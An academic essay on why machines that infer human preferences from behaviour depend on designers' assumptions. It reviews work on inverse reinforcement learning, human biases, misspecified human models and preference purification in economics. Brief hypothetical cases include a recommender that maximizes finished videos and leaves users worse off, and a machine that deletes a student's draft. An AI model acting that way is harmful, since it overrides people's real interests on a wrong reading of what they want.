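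Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an explanation of a person's behaviour also carries information about the explainer's cultural background, their personality within that culture, their past, and even how the question was presented to them. They cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller, who asked Americans and Indians to explain the same behaviour and found systematic differences. According to Armstrong's summary in *Is my result wrong*, Americans typically pointed to features of the person who acted, while Indians gave more weight to the circumstances.

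Suppose the woman eats a second slice of cake whenever she visits her mother-in-law. A designer who looks first at character may conclude that she loves cake, and that designer's machine will stock her kitchen with it. Another designer may think that nobody in her position could politely refuse, so that designer's machine will learn nothing about her taste from the visits. Both might say they had only described what happened. But Miller studied how people explain actions, not how engineers model humans, so her results don't show how often engineers would disagree like this.

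People within one culture disagree too. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles. In its usual form, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The two choices differ only in that the first adds an 89% chance of $1 million to both options. According to a standard axiom of decision theory, adding the same thing to both options should not change which one a person prefers, so one of the two preferences must be a mistake.

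Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about which answers were rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A designer who accepts the axiom will model this pattern as an error, and must then decide which of the two choices reflects what the person wants. A designer who rejects it can take both choices at face value and infer that the person places a special value on certainty.

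The same problem appears in Gorman and Armstrong's simulation of a system that recommends videos. They give every user five numbers for preferences, such as genre and storyline, and five for irrationalities, such as a weakness for cliffhangers. A mismatch of either kind makes the user less likely to finish a video, by the same amount, but only the preferences count towards the value the user gets from it. A system that had full information about its users and maximized finished videos got them to finish about 77% of videos, but left them worse off than if they had done something else. A system that selected videos by preference alone got them to finish about 46% and left them better off.

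The simulation shows how much can depend on telling preferences apart from irrationalities, but Gorman and Armstrong decided themselves which was which. If a designer moved cliffhangers to the list of preferences and storylines to the list of irrationalities, the formula for what people watch would stay the same, but the system that serves users would choose videos for their cliffhangers. Some viewers enjoy suspense, and the viewing figures could not show that the designer was wrong to count it as a preference.

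### Are these assumptions really about values?

Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result with David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from facts about what is without a further assumption. They treat behaviour as the "is" and the reward function as the "ought", which is why they call the missing assumptions normative.

One objection is that every inference from data needs a prior. A physicist could describe the universe with laws that list every event. That description fits all the data, and writing it takes only a few more instructions than the shortest program that produces those events. Physicists reject it in favour of ordinary laws, and few people would call that a value judgement.

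But physicists prefer one theory to another largely because the two predict different results for experiments that nobody has yet done. When two formulations predict the same result for every possible experiment, as two early versions of quantum mechanics did, an engineer can use either one and build the same device. A machine that infers preferences, however, acts on the part of the explanation that makes no difference to the predictions. The five explanations of the woman's choices predict the same behaviour in everything she will ever do, but a designer who chooses between them is choosing how the machine will treat her. One explanation leads it to keep cake away from her, and another leads it to give her as much as possible.

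The objection succeeds against some uses of the word "normative". Gorman and Armstrong give as one example the assumption that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry and not enjoying it. This looks like ordinary psychology, even if behaviour alone can't prove it. But they also list the rule that moral values are more important than tastes, and the instruction to remove a person's unconscious prejudices and fears. Both of these are value judgements by any definition, and many people would reject the rule about moral values when choosing what to eat.

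The comparison with Hume also needs care, because whether the woman wants cake is a question about her, separate from whether she ought to want it. Spizzirri (2026) objects in *The Specification Trap* that training a machine on people's rankings captures only what they prefer, not what they ought to prefer. This is a weak objection to Russell, who wants the machine to serve the preferences people have.

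Another of Spizzirri's points is stronger. Someone who picks option A over option B might be expressing a deep commitment, a passing whim, a wish to fit in, a misunderstanding, or an attempt to influence what the machine does next. The record of the choice is the same in every case. A designer who says the machine should follow deep commitments and ignore whims has made a value judgement, even if psychologists could always tell the two apart.

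Spizzirri also objects to the assistance game's assumption that people have a utility function, which he calls a normative commitment disguised as a modelling choice. He relies mainly on Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, which would mean that no utility function could represent them all. If Berlin is right, a person may have no utility function, but the machine is designed to be uncertain only about which one she has. Berlin's view is influential but contested, and Spizzirri treats it as more settled than it is.

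### Evidence from inside the head

These results all concern behaviour, and there may be other evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this in an appendix with a poker game. Alice has a very strong hand, a full house of kings and tens, which Bob can beat only if he holds the last two tens. That is unlikely given the cards, but Bob has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls rather than folding. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that she probably will. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact negatives of each other, and she calls under both.

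If Alice were a computer program, someone could read her code to find out which of two reward functions she has, even though her decision to call fits both. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. So evidence about how a person reaches a choice can distinguish between explanations that fit the choice equally well.

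But this works only if the parts of the program labelled "cards" and "chance of winning" really represent those things, and a human brain has no such labels. The researcher Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether even a perfect model of the brain would help, and guessed that it would not without a further rule for reading beliefs, preferences and biases off the model.

A reader who commented on *Is my result wrong* thought that this made the problem look stranger than it is. Someone who simulated a computer atom by atom would not find any files in it either, and could "prove" in the same way that computers have none. The reader's solution was to make a rough assumption, such as that the files are what appears when you open the file viewer. For people, the reader suggested assuming that their actions serve their values better than most other possible actions would. This is sensible, but it is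 still an assumption about the planner. The comparison also fails in an important way, because the people who built the computer decided what counts as a file, whereas nobody has decided which of the woman's brain processes count as her preferences.

Neuroscience could still narrow the range of explanations considerably. If researchers found that the woman plans each morning to avoid cake, and that seeing one in the evening triggers a craving that blocks the plan, that would be strong evidence against the greedy explanation of how she chooses. It would not show whether the craving is one of her preferences or an obstacle to them. A designer could reasonably side with the plan, since she made it calmly and with her health in mind, but someone with the same evidence could side with the craving, since plenty of people think that what they want most is what they feel most strongly.

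### People mostly agree about each other

People seem to infer each other's preferences every day, which Armstrong and Mindermann say is impossible. They work out what their friends want by watching them, and the friends often confirm that they got it right. Armstrong takes up this objection in *Is my result wrong* and accepts most of it. He thinks evolution has given people similar "empathy modules" for judging what others want. When two people watch a third, they come to similar conclusions, and the third person, who knows her own thoughts, usually agrees. He concludes that nobody can infer preferences from behaviour without assumptions, and that people can infer each other's preferences because they share those assumptions.

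This explains why designers may not notice that they are making value judgements. Armstrong imagines a programmer who builds a detector for clickbait, headlines that people click on but would not really want to read about. The programmer collects examples, trains a neural network on them, and adjusts the settings until the results look right. This feels like debugging, but the programmer chose the examples by judging what readers really want, and uses the same judgement to decide when the results look right. Gorman and Armstrong likewise warn that programmers may build in such assumptions without realizing it when they correct "obvious errors" or attach "obvious" labels to data.

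Armstrong doesn't think the programmer has done anything wrong, since most people would judge the headlines in much the same way. If the woman would make the same assumption as the programmer, the programmer is hardly imposing anything on her. But he warns that people don't agree perfectly, especially across cultures, and that these shared instincts work well only in typical situations. They may fail when powerful machines change the world in ways no human has experienced.

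Philosophers faced a similar problem before anyone tried to build these machines. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), Donald Davidson imagined someone interpreting a speaker whose language is completely unknown. The speaker says a certain sentence whenever it rains. It could mean "it is raining", said by someone who is right about the weather, or "it is dry", said by someone who is always wrong. The interpreter has to work out what the speaker means and what she believes at the same time, much as the machine has to work out both a planner and a reward function. Davidson's solution was the principle of charity, under which the interpreter assumes that the speaker is right about most things, as the interpreter sees them. He thought this assumption was necessary because without it there would be no reason to credit the speaker with beliefs at all.

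In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), David Lewis applied the principle of charity to desires as well as beliefs. He argued that an interpreter should represent a person as wanting what she ought to want, which in practice means what the interpreter would want in her place. To the objection that this is only the interpreter's opinion, he replied by asking whether the reader would rather use somebody else's. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he added that it is too easy to find perverse beliefs and desires that fit a person's behaviour, so the interpreter must presume from the start that people want sensible things, such as a long life.

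The principle of charity is a good answer to the most extreme part of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. If a being has to be roughly rational before it makes sense to say that it wants anything, then any designer could exclude the anti-greedy planner, whatever their own tastes, because doing so only applies the idea of a preference.

Charity helps less when designers are likely to disagree. For the woman with the cake, being charitable about her reasoning means assuming that she chooses what she wants, which suggests that she wants the cake. Being charitable about her desires means assuming that she wants something sensible, such as good health, which suggests that she lapses in the evenings. Lewis asks for both kinds of charity, but here they support conflicting conclusions. The designer has to decide which matters more, and one who worries about diet may well decide differently from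 one who thinks people should be left alone to enjoy their food.

### Whose judgements should the machine use?

Armstrong and Mindermann still hope to find a minimal set of normative assumptions, about the planner or the reward function, that would let a machine infer the rest from data. One obvious source is the shared judgements people make about one another. The poker example in their appendix instead derives Alice's preferences from her algorithm, without using anyone's opinion. The next section covers other researchers' attempts to learn the planner itself from data.

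Gorman and Armstrong think that listing all the assumptions by hand would be prohibitively complex. They expect programmers to repeatedly try some assumptions, see what the machine does, and revise the assumptions. The programmers would then rely on their own reactions to judge when the machine had inferred people's preferences correctly.

Armstrong's research agenda of 2019 gives the person a larger role. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), the machine does most of the inference, while people build in the right assumptions and the method for combining preferences. Armstrong starts from the comparisons people make in their minds, such as "I would rather be rich than poor". To find them, the machine asks short hypothetical questions that disturb the person as little as possible, because a long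 conversation could create preferences she did not have before. It weights each comparison by how strongly she holds it. Then it adjusts these weights using her wishes about her own wishes, such as wanting to be more generous, and combines everything into one utility function.

The machine might find that the woman would enjoy the cake, would like to be healthier, wishes she had more willpower, and doesn't want to become someone who worries about every meal. All four preferences are hers, but the designer still decides how much her wish for willpower should reduce the weight given to her appetite, and the result may depend on that decision. Armstrong openly treats the starting point as a choice too, because no fact requires anyone to identify a person's preferences with these mental comparisons. He wants designers to keep their own views about how to combine preferences separate from the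 person's, and to notice when they override the person's views. He suspects that they will sometimes have to, since most people have never thought about how to combine their preferences.

Her own judgements are not a fixed standard either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently depending on the order of the questions, and that they are partly blind to their own biases. If the woman says in the morning that she eats too much cake, and in the evening that she was being too strict, the machine needs a rule about which statement counts for more. A designer might ask a panel of other people instead, which would give a more stable answer, but they would judge by their own culture's ideas about food and self-control, which she may not share.

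Spizzirri argues that this problem has no end, because wishes about how to settle conflicts between values are themselves values and so conflict too. Somebody must either stop at an arbitrary point or go on forever. He is right that the designer has to stop somewhere, but some stopping points are less arbitrary than others. A machine that follows the woman's own considered view of her evenings gives her a say she would not have if it followed an engineer's. The designer can defend that choice by saying that people should have authority over their own lives, a value judgement that most of the machine's users would probably accept.

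## The case that human error is a scientific question

Many researchers who build machines that infer preferences accept that behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from mistakes, but they think designers can also use evidence from psychology and economics. Researchers in these fields have studied human error for decades and have found, for example, that people underestimate how long a task will take and overestimate their control over chance events. On this view, a designer picks a model of human behaviour much as an engineer picks a model of friction. A poor model gives poor results, and better psychology improves the model, whatever the designer thinks people ought to want.

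Noisy rationality could be much improved as a model of human error, because it treats every mistake as random. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A machine that assumes noisy rationality will conclude that this person wants to smoke. It will also predict the person's future smoking well, so a designer who judged it by its predictions would see nothing wrong.

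### Temptation and false beliefs

Evans and colleagues simulated a person walking through streets to find somewhere to eat. Their human model multiplies the value of a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where k sets how impatient the walker is. Suppose that k is 1, a doughnut is worth 6 to her and a meal at the vegetarian café is worth 10 (invented numbers). At the start, the doughnut shop is three steps away and the café is five. The doughnut is then worth 6/4 = 1.5 and the café meal 10/6 = 1.67, so she sets off for the café. When she passes the doughnut shop on the way, the doughnut is worth the full 6, while the café meal, still two steps away, is worth 10/3 = 3.3, so she goes in for the doughnut.

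A machine can run the same calculation backwards. If she made no random mistakes, she would have set out for the café only if it was worth more than 9 to her, and she would have given in to the doughnut only if the café was worth less than 18. So setting out for the café and ending up in a doughnut shop is evidence that she values the café one and a half to three times as much as a doughnut.

Evans and colleagues call this walker Alice and describe her as naive because she doesn't foresee that she will give in to temptation. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer road that avoids the temptation. The model also allows for false beliefs. If Beth's road leads past a noodle shop that has closed, her detour might mean that she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed. The machine starts from uniform priors and assigns a probability to each combination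 of preferences, beliefs, impatience and randomness.

Evans and colleagues then compared the model's explanations with those of human subjects. In one experiment, 120 people saw two earlier trips that suggested a liking for the café, and then rated several explanations of Alice's walk or Beth's. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding it highest for Beth. In another, 71 people saw one of the walks without the earlier trips and wrote their own explanations, such as "He did not know there was a closer location". The same three explanations ranked highest for the people and the model. In both cases, false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation, which explains the walk only for a narrow range of values, like the 9 to 18 above.

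The last experiment used the three trips described earlier, two to a doughnut shop and one to the café. Of 50 people, 54% concluded that the walker preferred the café, close to the model's probability of 59%. The reported margin of error is 7 points, so people may have been evenly split. An even split would still count against the idea that people simply assume the most frequent choice is the preferred one.

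These experiments are good evidence of how people explain each other's behaviour, but weaker evidence that the explanations are correct, because Evans and colleagues used people's judgements as the standard for judging the model. They plausibly argue that people have expertise in simple, familiar situations. But this expertise is the same shared instinct that, according to Armstrong, supplies the missing normative assumptions. Everyone in the experiment could agree that Alice had given in to temptation and still be wrong, because she might have been happy with her doughnut. Evans and colleagues list finding another standard as a priority for later work.

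### Learning the errors from data

Evans and colleagues decided in advance which errors their model would include. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, asked whether a machine could learn the errors instead. They describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early but misses the deadline after wrongly expecting the work to take two weeks. A machine that modelled only hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student likes writing late into the night, and delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

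Their machine represents the planner as a neural network, which takes a map and a reward function and produces a walker's moves. Once the network has learned how a walker plans, the machine searches for the rewards that would make it produce the moves it observed. Shah and colleagues tested this on simulated walkers in grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or a penalty. Five of the walkers had biases:

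- a naive hyperbolic discounter;
- a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter;
- a myopic walker, who plans only a few steps ahead;
- an overconfident walker, who underestimates the risk of slipping off course;
- an underconfident walker, who overestimates that risk.

They added an unbiased walker and created a second version of each of the six that also made random mistakes. The score is the reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum possible.

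In one version, the machine learned how a walker errs from 7,000 examples that included the walker's true rewards, then inferred the rewards in another 1,000. In the other, it had 8,000 examples and no rewards. It first trained a network to imitate a simulated perfect planner, then adjusted the network and its estimate of the rewards together to fit the walker's behaviour.

| Human model | Average score, all 12 walkers | Naive walker | Naive walker with random mistakes | Correct predictions of the naive walker's moves |
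|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 67.0% | 86.4% | 52.8% | 60.1% |
| Assumed noisily rational | 79.7% | 74.4% | 77.3% | 59.4% |
| Learned, some rewards known | 89.5% | 91.1% | 98.5% | 58.6% |
| Learned, starting near optimal | 86.4% | 87.5% | 75.8% | 61.8% |
| Learned, starting from nothing | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 71.1% |
| Assumed optimal, exact calculation | 71.9% | 96.1% | 47.7% | 24.9% |

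On average, learning beat both of the standard assumptions. Much of the advantage came from not having to guess in advance whether the walker made random mistakes. When the naive walker made no random mistakes, the machine that assumed optimality did nearly as well as the one that started near optimal, but it did much worse when she made them. The version that learned without rewards did slightly worse than the machine that assumed noisy rationality when the naive walker made random mistakes.

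The last row replaces the network with an exact calculation. For the naive walker, this calculation used a slightly wrong human model but still scored higher than either learned model. Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's inaccuracy lowered scores more than learning the biases raised them. That is true of the walkers who made no random mistakes, but the exact calculation failed badly on most of the others, so it averaged only 71.9% over all twelve.

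The network that started from nothing predicted the naive walker's moves on new maps better than any other version, yet the rewards it inferred were almost useless. A designer who picked the version that predicted best would have ended up with the one that served the walker worst. Shah and colleagues expected this failure from Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result, because this version was built without the assumption that the walker is reasonably good at getting what she wants.

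The successful versions therefore still needed assumptions. Both assumed that a walker plans the same way on similar maps. This is a factual claim, though a strong one, since people probably have different biases in different tasks. One version also assumed that the walker is close to optimal, which resembles the principle of charity. The other required knowing what the walker wanted in seven out of eight examples, which Shah and colleagues knew because they had written the walkers' reward functions.

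With real people, somebody has to supply that information. This is easy for some tasks. A chess player wants to win, so a researcher can measure how far ahead she tends to plan and build that into a model of her other decisions. This is probably the strongest form of the scientific view, because the researcher measures the error where nobody disputes the goal. It works less well for the woman and her cake. A researcher would need evenings when everyone already knew whether she really wanted the cake, and would have to assume that she plans as far ahead at dinner as she does at chess.

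Machines can do well with predictions of behaviour when the goal is fairly clear. *AssistanceZero*, the 2025 paper on large assistance games, names modelling users accurately and planning under uncertainty as the two obstacles to using such games in complex settings. Its assistant uses a neural network to predict the user's actions and the rewards. In a study, the assistant significantly reduced the number of actions human participants took to complete building tasks in the video game Minecraft. Someone who wants a virtual house will usually be glad to get it in fewer steps, but counting steps would be a poor way to judge a machine that helps cook dinner, because some people enjoy cooking.

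### How much a wrong human model costs

No model of humans will be perfect, so the scientific view depends on small errors in the model doing little harm. If that holds, two competent designers with slightly different models will build machines that treat people in much the same way.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including loss aversion, optimism and an illusion of control over chance. They calculated the machine's probabilities exactly wherever they could, so neural network error doesn't affect their main results. They found that irrational behaviour can be more informative than rational behaviour if the machine models it correctly.

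In their driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever speed she preferred. After watching her, the machine assigned a probability of about 25% to the true reward function out of four candidates, no better than a guess. A driver who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed. From her driving, the machine typically assigned the true function about 50%. These percentages are converted from the paper's logarithmic scores.

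Chan and colleagues found that using the wrong model of a person's irrationality harmed the machine's inferences far more than the irrationality itself. A machine that treated an irrational person as noisily rational could do worse than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its prior. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because she never notices a larger one further off. The machine assumes she is choosing between the two, and infers that the nearby reward can't be worth much less than the other.

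Chan and colleagues also found that an approximate model is often good enough. A machine that assumed the right type of irrationality but the wrong degree still did much better, in many cases, than one that assumed noisy rationality. A machine that assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness also did better, for instance when it assumed that a person discounts the future steeply but she looks only a few steps ahead.

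This is encouraging for cases like the student's, where a psychologist can recognize the type of error. It helps less when people disagree about whether there is an error at all. Whether the woman is giving in to temptation or enjoying her dinner is a question about the type, which Chan and colleagues' machine needed to get roughly right.

### Two theorems about small errors

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied the cost of small errors mathematically. They measure the error in a human model by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's true behaviour, which for one situation is

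D = sum over actions a of [true probability of a × log(true probability of a / model's probability of a)]

If someone eats cake 70% of the time and the model predicts 65%, D is about 0.006. If she eats it 99% of the time and the model predicts 1%, D is about 4.5.

Their first theorem applies to actions that vary continuously, such as turning a steering wheel. For any human model, any set of observed actions and any limit on D, however small, there is a possible person whose preferences the machine gets badly wrong. This person stays within the limit in every situation, and the observed actions were the most likely ones for them. Yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half of the largest squared difference between any two reward functions in the hypothesis space.

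The proof constructs this person from the data. Suppose the machine recorded a driver turning the wheel by exactly 12.3 degrees. The constructed driver behaves as the model predicts, except for an extremely narrow spike in her probabilities at 12.3 degrees. The spike is too narrow to affect D much, but it contains the one action the machine observed. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen in practice, and they are surely right, because people's habits don't depend on which of their actions a machine happened to record.

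Their second theorem gives a guarantee. On average over possible data,

squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2/c) × average D

If c is 1 and the average D is 0.02, the squared error is at most 0.04, so the inferred reward is typically off by no more than about 0.2. Halving the model's error halves this limit on the squared error, so a designer can tighten the guarantee by improving the psychological model.

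The guarantee requires strong log-concavity, which means that as the reward parameters change, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards at a rate of at least c. So if raising a reward has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make that action more likely again. Hong and colleagues give the example that someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla if chocolate gets even better.

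They acknowledge that simple exceptions exist, and Beth could easily be one. Suppose the only doughnut shop is on the short road to the café. If she cares little about the café, she takes the short road to get a doughnut. If she likes the café somewhat more, she takes the long road to avoid temptation. If she loves the café, she can trust herself to walk past the shop, so she takes the short road. The condition is also hard to check for real people, because it concerns how they would behave if their preferences were different.

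Even where the condition holds, the guarantee can be too weak to be useful. Hong and colleagues derive a limit on D for people who undervalue the future. Their formula gives a limit of 800 when there are five possible moves, rewards are no larger than 1, the person multiplies a reward's value by 0.95 for each step of delay, and the model uses 0.99. By comparison, a model that is almost completely wrong about a choice between two foods has a D of only 4.5.

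Hong and colleagues' experiments are more reassuring than this formula. In three small grid worlds, a simulated walker could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or continue to a goal whose value the machine had to infer. Each move had a 30% chance of taking the walker off course. The researchers made the walker either short-sighted or overconfident about staying on course. In both cases, small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred value of the goal.

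Hong and colleagues also used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The machine had to infer the pad's position, a number between 0 and 1, from how someone flew. They recorded ten people and trained a program to imitate them. These players tended to allow too little for gravity and crashed before reaching pads off to one side. As Hong and colleagues gradually changed the machine's model of the human from a near-perfect pilot to the imitation of the players, its estimate of the pad's position kept improving, and they saw no sign that a small error in the model could ruin the estimate.

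This is the best evidence here that ordinary human errors are unlike the spike in the first theorem. But everyone agrees that a lander should reach the pad, so nobody had to decide whether crashing was a mistake or a preference. The theorems also leave that question out, because they assume that the data would identify a single reward function if the human model were correct.

### Which errors each human model tolerates

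*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) works out which errors the standard human models can tolerate, assuming unlimited data. Noisy rationality tolerates errors fairly well. If the person takes every possible action at least sometimes, and the best one most often, the machine learns a reward function whose best policy is correct, even if her mistakes don't follow the pattern it assumes. But to rank all policies correctly, it can be wrong only about the randomness parameter β.

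A machine that assumes a person acts optimally treats whatever she does as the best thing she could have done, so if she makes a mistake, it misidentifies the best policy. Even if she does act optimally, her behaviour doesn't show how she would rank the options she never takes.

These results support the common preference for noisy rationality, but the tolerance does not extend to the disagreement about cake. If the woman really wants to be healthy and eats cake on most evenings, her best option is not the one she chooses most often.

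In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that under all the standard models, any error in a machine's discount rate, however small, can lead to a very large error in the reward function it infers. In 2023, they had presumed that a machine with a nearly correct discount rate would learn a nearly correct reward function.

Suppose a machine estimates that a woman values next month's money at 90% of today's, when the true figure is 91%. Someone offers her $900 now if she repays $1,000 next month. By the machine's calculation, the repayment costs her the equivalent of $900 today, so she should be indifferent. It actually costs her $910, so she usually refuses. The machine may infer that she dislikes debt by an amount worth $10. If the loan is a thousand times larger, the supposed dislike is worth $10,000, though the error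 is still one percentage point. Researchers' estimates of how people discount the future vary by much more than that.

Skalse and Abate also show that a tiny change in behaviour can correspond to a large change in preferences. Under noisy rationality, a person who picks cake 50.5% of the time prefers cake, and one who picks it 49.5% of the time prefers fruit. On their scale, which ignores the overall size of rewards, these two people are complete opposites. Mistaking one preference for the other may be harmless if the person hardly cares what she eats. But someone who cares a great deal and chooses very erratically would produce the same percentages, and for her the mistake could matter a lot.

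Skalse and Abate disagree with Hong and colleagues partly because they use a different scale to compare reward functions. Hong and colleagues measure the plain distance between the functions. Skalse and Abate object that this distance can be large when one function is a multiple of the other, although both recommend the same behaviour, and tiny when two functions recommend opposite behaviour, if all the rewards are small. They also criticize Hong and colleagues for assuming that only one reward function fits the data best, and for not establishing whether log-concavity usually holds.

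The first two objections seem right, but they don't invalidate the Lunar Lander result. Skalse and Abate ask for a guarantee that covers every possible reward function, while Hong and colleagues mostly measured how well the machine did in particular tasks. A designer can reasonably expect good psychology to help in tasks like those, but can't promise that a nearly accurate model will work fairly well for everyone. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the reward functions the machine considers might help, but they add that this is not straightforward, because the true reward function has to be among those that remain.

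### What makes a choice a mistake?

In nearly all of this research, somebody already knew what the person wanted. Chan and colleagues simulated people instead of recruiting them because, to check the machine's answers, they would have needed to know each volunteer's true reward function. They could have learned it only by making assumptions about the volunteer's irrationalities. If those assumptions were wrong, they write, they "would remain deluded about the subjects' true preferences".

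Even when people make no mistakes, their preferences can be hard to infer without some standard of what is better. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017), in *Preference Identification*, imagine an experimenter who offers a subject a series of paired options, and the subject always chooses the one he prefers. They show that after any finite number of choices, the experimenter may still wrongly conclude that the subject is indifferent between all the options. They solve this by assuming that his preferences respect some objective order, for instance that he would rather have more of every good than less. Hardly anyone would dispute that people prefer more money to less. But Chambers and colleagues say it would be unreasonable to require an objective order when people choose between schools, because everyone would have to rank the schools the same way.

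Welfare economists traditionally judged a policy by whether it gives people what they prefer, and inferred preferences from choices. That became difficult when psychologists showed that people's choices depend on details such as how the options are presented. Many economists responded by treating departures from rational choice as mistakes and trying to reconstruct what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, call this preference purification.

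Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to rely on as little of this judgement as possible in their 2009 paper *Beyond Revealed Preference*. They count one option as better for a person than another only if she never chooses the other when both are available. They then let the analyst set aside choices that people made while misunderstanding their situation. Their example is an American in Britain who looks left, sees no traffic and steps into the road because she doesn't realise that cars are coming from the right, not because she wants to be hit.

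This works well when the mistake concerns a fact, such as which side of the road people drive on or, in the student's case, the deadline. The woman who orders fruit in the morning and eats cake in the evening knows what both foods are and how they will affect her. Bernheim and Rangel's rule therefore doesn't rank either food above the other, unless the analyst finds a reason to discard her morning or evening choice. An economist can leave the foods unranked, but a machine that shops for her has to buy something. If it buys both, she will probably eat the cake.

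In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante and colleagues argue that purification goes wrong earlier, by implicitly assuming that a person has an inner rational agent with stable preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts what it does. They consider this picture psychologically and philosophically problematic. A preference-inferring machine relies on a similar picture, in which the reward function represents what the inner agent wants and the planner's biases are the shell.

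Suppose a canteen puts cake at the front of the counter, and a woman takes it. When the canteen puts fruit at the front, she takes fruit. An economist who wants to purify her preferences would ask what she would choose if she reasoned correctly. But she may not have reasoned incorrectly on either day, and may just have noticed one food first and liked the look of it. If so, correcting her reasoning won't show which food she really prefers, and she may have no settled preference. A designer could still write a human model that treats position on the counter as a bias, and the machine would then report a preference even if she had none.

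The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied to the critique. In *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) clarified what they meant by behavioural welfare economics and conceded that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they had attacked. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how well someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. An economist who uses the structural idea can ask which preferences would make the woman's attitudes coherent, without supposing that a perfect reasoner is hidden inside her. The paper accepts that this version of purification still faces two pressing challenges.

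The structural defence removes the inner agent, which is an improvement. It also suits a designer, who needs only a useful description of the woman and doesn't have to claim that her brain contains a reward function. But coherence often permits more than one answer. Her attitudes would fit together if she decided that health matters more and treated the cake as a lapse, but also if she decided that her morning plans were too strict, or that she wants fruit on some occasions and cake on others. Psychologists might be able to tell the designer which of these changes she would find easiest to live with, but the designer would still have to decide whether that is the right test.

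## Whether evidence overrides the designer's prior

Even a designer with a good human model has to choose a prior. A designer accused of building opinions into it can reply that the prior is only a starting point, and that a person's behaviour will outweigh it once the machine has watched her for long enough. This is often true, and Bayes' rule shows how quickly it can happen.

### How quickly evidence corrects a prior

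Suppose a machine compares the truth about a person with one rival explanation. Each observation that supports the truth is four times as probable under the truth as under the rival, and each misleading observation counts against the truth by the same factor. If n is the number of supporting observations minus the number of misleading ones, then

odds on the truth afterwards = odds beforehand × 4^n

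| Probability of the truth at the start | n needed to pass 95% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3 |
| 1% | 6 |
| One in a million | 13 |
| One in 10^400 | 667 |

The last row covers the roughly 10^400 possible goals in *AssistanceZero*, assuming they all start out equally probable. A very large hypothesis space is therefore less of an obstacle than it sounds, provided each observation is this informative.

Under human model A from the cake example, a woman who wants to be healthy goes without cake on 80% of evenings, so n grows by an average of 0.6 an evening. A machine that starts at 50% needs about five evenings to pass 95%, and one that starts at 1% needs about ten. Although their designers disagreed widely, the second machine needs only about five more evenings.

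Enough evidence overrides the designer's prior if the hypothesis space contains the true reward function, the human model is right, and the data distinguish the candidates. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) rely on a standard statistical result that the machine's average estimate converges on the truth if the prior gives the truth any probability above zero. But their theorems assume that people are perfectly or noisily rational and that the machine models them that way. When the human model is wrong, more evenings of data can strengthen the wrong conclusion, as in the cake example.

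The data may also be weak. Under model B, someone who wants to be healthy eats cake on 70% of evenings and someone who wants cake eats it on 80%, so a single evening provides very little evidence. If the woman wants to be healthy, a machine that starts out 50% confident of this takes roughly 105 evenings to pass 95%, and one that starts at 1% takes about 270, so the designer's prior affects the machine's conclusion for months.

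Sometimes no amount of data will override the designer's prior. Models B and C both fit a woman who eats cake on 70% of evenings, but under B she wants to be healthy and under C she wants cake. If the designer gives B a prior probability of 90% and C 10%, the machine will still give B a probability of about 90% after observing ten thousand dinners.

Inverse reinforcement learning usually leaves several reward functions that fit the observed behaviour equally well. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, point out that these functions can lead to different behaviour when the person's circumstances change, so the choice between them has to be based on something other than the data.

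### Preferences that the designer leaves out

No amount of evidence can recover a preference that starts with a probability of zero. Milli and colleagues measured how much harm this can do. In their model, a person gives a robot an order at each step, sometimes by mistake, and the robot either follows it or does what it estimates she would prefer. If the robot's assumptions are correct, a robot that acts on its average estimate of her preferences never does worse on average than a robot that always obeys, and it does better if she ever makes a mistake.

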